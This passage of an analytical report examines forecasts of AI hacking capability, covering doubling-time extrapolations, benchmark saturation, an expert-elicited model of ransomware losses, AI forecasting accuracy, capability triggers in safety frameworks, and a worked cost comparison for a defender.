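If a time horizon doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/D) in a year. The table applies this formula to AISI's doubling-time estimates for hacking from November 2025 (8 months) and February 2026 (4.7 months), and to the 4 months that AISI gets from METR's software data when it includes Mythos Preview. The last column shows when the horizon would reach 40 hours, a working week, starting from Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes in September 2025.

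| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years | 40 hours reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | July 2030 |
| 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 34 times | July 2028 |
| 4 months | 8 times | 64 times | February 2028 |

These dates are only illustrations, because models released in 2026 were already above both of AISI's hacking trends. But they show how much the choice of trend matters. Using the slowest trend instead of the fastest moves the date by almost two and a half years. If the 16-minute starting figure were double the true value, each date would move by one doubling time, or four to eight months.

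The shape of the curve matters even more. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) argues from METR's data that progress is levelling off or possibly linear. Under the 4.7-month doubling trend, a 16-minute horizon is growing by about 2.4 minutes a month. At that constant rate, it would take more than 80 years to reach 40 hours. The paper presents its method as an alternative to the exponential view, not a refutation. METR's record horizon at 80% success has since roughly doubled in a single step, which is hard to reconcile with a plateau, though one jump isn't enough to establish the curve's shape.

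When researchers have checked extrapolations against later results, the forecasts have often been modestly too low. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one scale of general capability. A forecast made on that scale in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress, even though the researchers chose that date to make the test difficult, as reasoning models were just arriving. The Cybench formula's forecast was 16 points too low.

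Extending a trend by date assumes that whatever has been improving the models will continue at the same rate. Even so, when Pimpale and colleagues checked their two-step method on older data, its typical error was 9.5 percentage points starting from release dates and 19.7 starting from the computing power used in training. Amodei's 2023 warning relied partly on computing power, and forecasts based on it are becoming harder to make. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined the public record for 62 AI systems and found only seven with both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. None of the closed models from 2026 in his sample had a compute estimate.

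Changes to a test can also look like changes in the pace of AI. Costa compared seven models that METR had measured on two versions of its test. Each doubling of the horizon on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). For the same models, a horizon that doubled every 7 months on the old version would therefore double about every 5.8 months on the new one.

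Testers' effort has a similar effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with the simple set-up used by Pimpale and colleagues, and 62.2% with the best public set-up. A trend line that mixes the two kinds of result partly measures testers' effort.

The latest part of the trend is the least certain because the tests are saturated. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks, so its true horizon could be near the length of the longest task or far beyond it. Even a model that could solve only 80% of all hacking tasks that long would have a 26% chance (0.8⁶) of solving all six in a random sample. Treating the test's ceiling as the model's limit would make progress seem to have stopped, and leaving out the saturated results would hide any recent acceleration.

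Harder tests solve this only if testers connect them to the old ones by running some of the same models on both. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% change in scale would take roughly 23 to 31 shared models, but the two comparisons he studied had seven and six.

### From a test score to expected losses

A bank or hospital couldn't work out how much to spend on defence from a forecast of hacking scores alone, even a perfect one. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, from December 2025, is an attempt to fill that gap with nine scenarios. Each combines a type of attacker, a target and a method, and they range from an amateur redirecting company invoices to a state spying on a government.

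The calculation begins with a world without useful AI. For ransomware attacks on small firms, the researchers assume ten criminal groups that each make 200 attempts a year. About 6.4% of attempts succeed, at a cost of about $0.8 million each:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The 6.4% is the product of the chances of success at each stage, because the researchers assume that every stage must succeed. Nine stages with a 75% chance each would give about 7.5%. If AI raised one stage from 75% to certain success, the total would rise only to 10%, so a large improvement in one skill can have a small effect on losses.

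Next, the researchers connect these numbers to scores on two tests, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench is a set of 40 real software flaws from programs that pay people to report them. The researchers choose five tasks of increasing difficulty from each test. For each task, they ask experts to suppose that AI can solve it and all the easier ones, then re-estimate each factor in the calculation, including the chance of success at each stage. Experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values.

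This takes a lot of work, since one scenario requires 50 such answers from each expert. The researchers approached 43 security experts, and nine took part in the Delphi study, which covered only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

Finally, a computer draws random values from each expert's ranges and multiplies them, many thousands of times. The result is a spread of possible losses instead of a single figure. For the small-firm scenario, the simulated experts' answers give these yearly losses:

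| AI available to attackers | Most likely loss | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Best models of autumn 2025 | $103 million | $8.8 million to $1.75 billion |
| Models that solve the hardest chosen tasks | $196 million | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

The $102 million baseline and the $103 million figure for the AI of autumn 2025 can't be compared directly, because the baseline multiplies the best guess for each factor, while $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution. Multiplying the simulated experts' most likely values, as the baseline does, gives 12 groups × 215 attempts × 11% × $0.91 million, or about $260 million, two and a half times the baseline. The same calculation for the stronger models gives about $590 million, nearly six times the baseline.

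The nine human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. It is not yet clear which group's forecasts are closer to the outcome.

The researchers compared the baseline with recorded ransom payments. They took the ransom income it implies for 100 criminals and scaled it up to the roughly 3,000 people they think work in this trade, which gave about $600 million a year. Recorded payments in 2024 were $813 million, so the baseline is at least plausible.

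The researchers say that no objectively verifiable data connects test scores to attackers' success, so they had to ask experts. They would prefer controlled trials that compare attacks with and without AI, but these are expensive and sometimes impossible, as with top-level state espionage. The laboratory trial in biology shows how badly an untested link can fail. The researchers also left any response by defenders out of their models and assumed that criminals can get past AI companies' safeguards. They advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

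The calculation is still useful for showing why people disagree. Two experts whose estimates of total losses differ tenfold can check whether they disagree about the number of criminals or the chance of success, and then look for evidence on that factor. But the calculation is of little use for models stronger than its tests can measure, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached the limit of Anthropic's version of Cybench about two months after the paper came out.

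### Asking AI for the forecast

Simulated experts would be more attractive if AI had a good record on this kind of question. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the Institute's own test. This was also a success for trend extrapolation, because the Institute had earlier extended a straight line through the scores and projected parity for late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

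ForecastBench takes its questions from economic, conflict and other data series and from forecasting sites. One of those sites, the RAND Forecasting Initiative, has asked about AI-enabled cyberattacks, but the Institute gives no separate results for dangerous capabilities. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) finds that the best AI forecasters match market consensus when they can search for information, but AI capabilities are not one of its nine subject areas, which range from finance to weather.

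*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) asked models to forecast AI progress. GPT-5.4 predicted that the top score without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert academic knowledge, would rise from 56.8% to 74% by October 2027. It is too early to check that forecast, and it doesn't cover hacking or laboratory work.

The claim of parity is also disputed. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the Institute compares new AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasting, but the Institute acknowledges the same problem and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. De Neufville (2026), who works with a company that makes AI forecasters, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that they are close to the best humans, though sometimes overconfident. He adds that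 decision-makers need to know why something is likely and what would change it, so a probability alone isn't enough.

### Acting on a measured level

A trigger ties an action to a measurement. Work on a specified defence begins when a model first reaches a specified score, whether that happens next month or in five years. AI companies' safety frameworks commonly take this form, requiring particular safeguards once a model reaches a given level of capability.

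The trigger has to be well below the dangerous level, because models keep improving while people build the defence. Suppose a hacking horizon of 40 hours would be dangerous and the defence takes 18 months to deploy. The table shows how low the trigger must be. The last column assumes tests only every six months, so a model could pass the trigger just after one test and go unnoticed until the next.

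| Doubling time | Trigger with constant testing | Trigger with a test every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 8.4 hours | 5 hours |
| 4.7 months | 2.8 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 4 months | 1.8 hours | 38 minutes |

Setting a trigger level still requires assuming a doubling time. On the fastest trend, a defence that takes 18 months must start when models are at less than a twentieth of the dangerous level. More frequent testing and faster deployment both allow a later trigger. In this example, a six-month defence could wait until models reached a horizon of about 14 hours on the fastest trend, if testing were continuous.

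Frequent testing is practical for hacking but much harder for laboratory skills, where a single trial can take more than a year. For biology, a high score on a written test could trigger cheap, easily reversed preparations, while expensive ones could depend on the result of a laboratory trial.

Researchers should also record forecasts before each trial, as Parry and colleagues did. If forecasters who know the models' test scores can predict what novices will achieve in the trial, those scores become more useful as triggers. Recording forecasts also makes it harder to decide afterwards that a result never mattered, as forecasters may have done with the virology test.

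A trigger can fail if the level is too high from the start. On AISI's short tasks, Mythos Preview had probably passed every level in the table by May 2026. A trigger can also fail if a sudden jump uses up the lead time. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the hacking trend, which is more than a third of an 18-month deployment.

Triggers can also produce false alarms. The virology result would have been a false alarm for anyone who took it to mean that novices could now do laboratory work. Whoever sets a trigger can also change it, as OpenAI did when it replaced its framework and stopped tracking persuasion.

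*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* makes the more basic criticism that a trigger's capability level doesn't measure risk, so it can't show how much a safeguard reduces risk or whether the safeguard is enough. This is a good reason to combine triggers with estimates of harm, but a weaker reason to replace triggers with those estimates, since the ones now available depend on an unverified link between scores and harm.

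### The faster trend or firmer evidence

AISI argues for planning on rapid progress because rapid growth appears across different models, methods and independent data, and because access to today's restricted capabilities may spread. It admits that its tests are imperfect, and it can't say when AI will reach any particular threshold. Open-weight models are only four to seven months behind on AISI's hacking tests, so a defence that takes 18 months to build would be ready long after they caught up if work began when the first closed model became dangerous. AISI concludes that organizations should invest in basic security now, during what it calls "a critical window to build resilience".

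If this view is wrong, organizations will have bought some defences years early and perhaps neglected more ordinary threats. Less is lost on measures that also work against human attackers, such as installing software updates promptly and keeping reliable backups. Restrictions on AI models would do more harm, because vaccine researchers and network defenders lose useful tools for as long as the restrictions last.

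The case for waiting starts from the gap between what AI can do in tests and what attackers do with it. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) sorted AI-assisted attacks by whether they had appeared only in research, in a few real cases or on a large scale. They found that most AI-driven attacks on software had appeared in research but were not yet widespread, while criminals were already using AI widely to deceive people. On this view, spending on defences against a hypothetical autonomous attacker takes money away from fighting fraud that is happening now. Robert Lee of the security company Dragos has a similar worry about talk of catastrophe. In biology, people who want firmer evidence can cite the measured result of the laboratory trial.

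Guo and colleagues expect AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. They recommend continuous monitoring rather than waiting, and they want defenders to get early access to new models. Their review predates the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and the Hugging Face intrusion of 2026.

Waiting for an attack can delay defences beyond the first attack, because criminals rarely describe their failures and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. Evidence of a change may therefore arrive long after the change itself, and work on a defence that takes 18 months would start only then. Early hacking incidents may be small enough to learn from, but the first clear biological incident could be an epidemic. The case for waiting is therefore much stronger if it means waiting for the results of regular uplift trials instead of for an attack.

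### A defender's decision

This example, with invented numbers, shows how the choice might look to one organization. Experts expect a dangerous hacking capability in 48 months, but that date may be three years too late, in which case the capability will arrive in month 12. A defence takes 18 months to deploy and costs $0.3 million a month to run. Once the capability exists, every month without the defence costs $2 million in expected losses. The example omits the cost of building the defence because it is the same under every plan.

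If the organization starts now, the defence is ready in month 18. By month 48 it has run for 30 months, at a cost of $9 million. If the danger arrives in month 12, the organization is also unprotected for six months, which costs another $12 million and brings the total to $21 million.

If it follows the forecast instead, it starts work on the defence in month 30 and has it ready in month 48. But if the danger appears in month 12, it starts then and has the defence ready in month 30. The 18 unprotected months cost $36 million, and running the defence from month 30 to month 48 costs $5.4 million, for a total of $41.4 million.

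The table adds two more plans. The first follows the forecast but has a trigger that gives six months' warning if the danger arrives early. The second assumes that 12 of the 18 months are preparation, such as designs, contracts and staff training. The organization prepares now, which adds $1 million, and starts the six-month installation only when the danger appears or at month 42, whichever comes first. Costs are in millions of dollars up to month 48.

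| Plan | Danger in month 12 | Danger in month 48 | Average if early arrival has a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start everything now | 21 | 9 | 11.4 |
| Follow the forecast | 41.4 | 0 | 8.3 |
| Follow the forecast, with a trigger | 31.2 | 0 | 6.2 |
| Prepare now, install later | 22 | 1 | 5.2 |

Starting everything now is better than simply following the forecast only if the chance of an early arrival is above about 31%. If that chance is above about 10%, preparing now is better than following the forecast, even with a trigger. Preparing now protects the organization almost as well as starting everything now, because installation can begin as soon as the preparation ends, and it costs little if the forecast was right.

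The 20% should refer to the arrival of an ability that attackers can use rather than a test score, because forecasts of practical ability may be late less often than forecasts of test scores.

The expected loss matters as much as the date. If each unprotected month cost $0.5 million instead of $2 million, starting immediately would be better than following the forecast only if the chance of an early arrival were at least about 79%. Estimates of such losses are very rough. In the ransomware model for small firms, the top of the published range for autumn 2025 AI is about 200 times the bottom.
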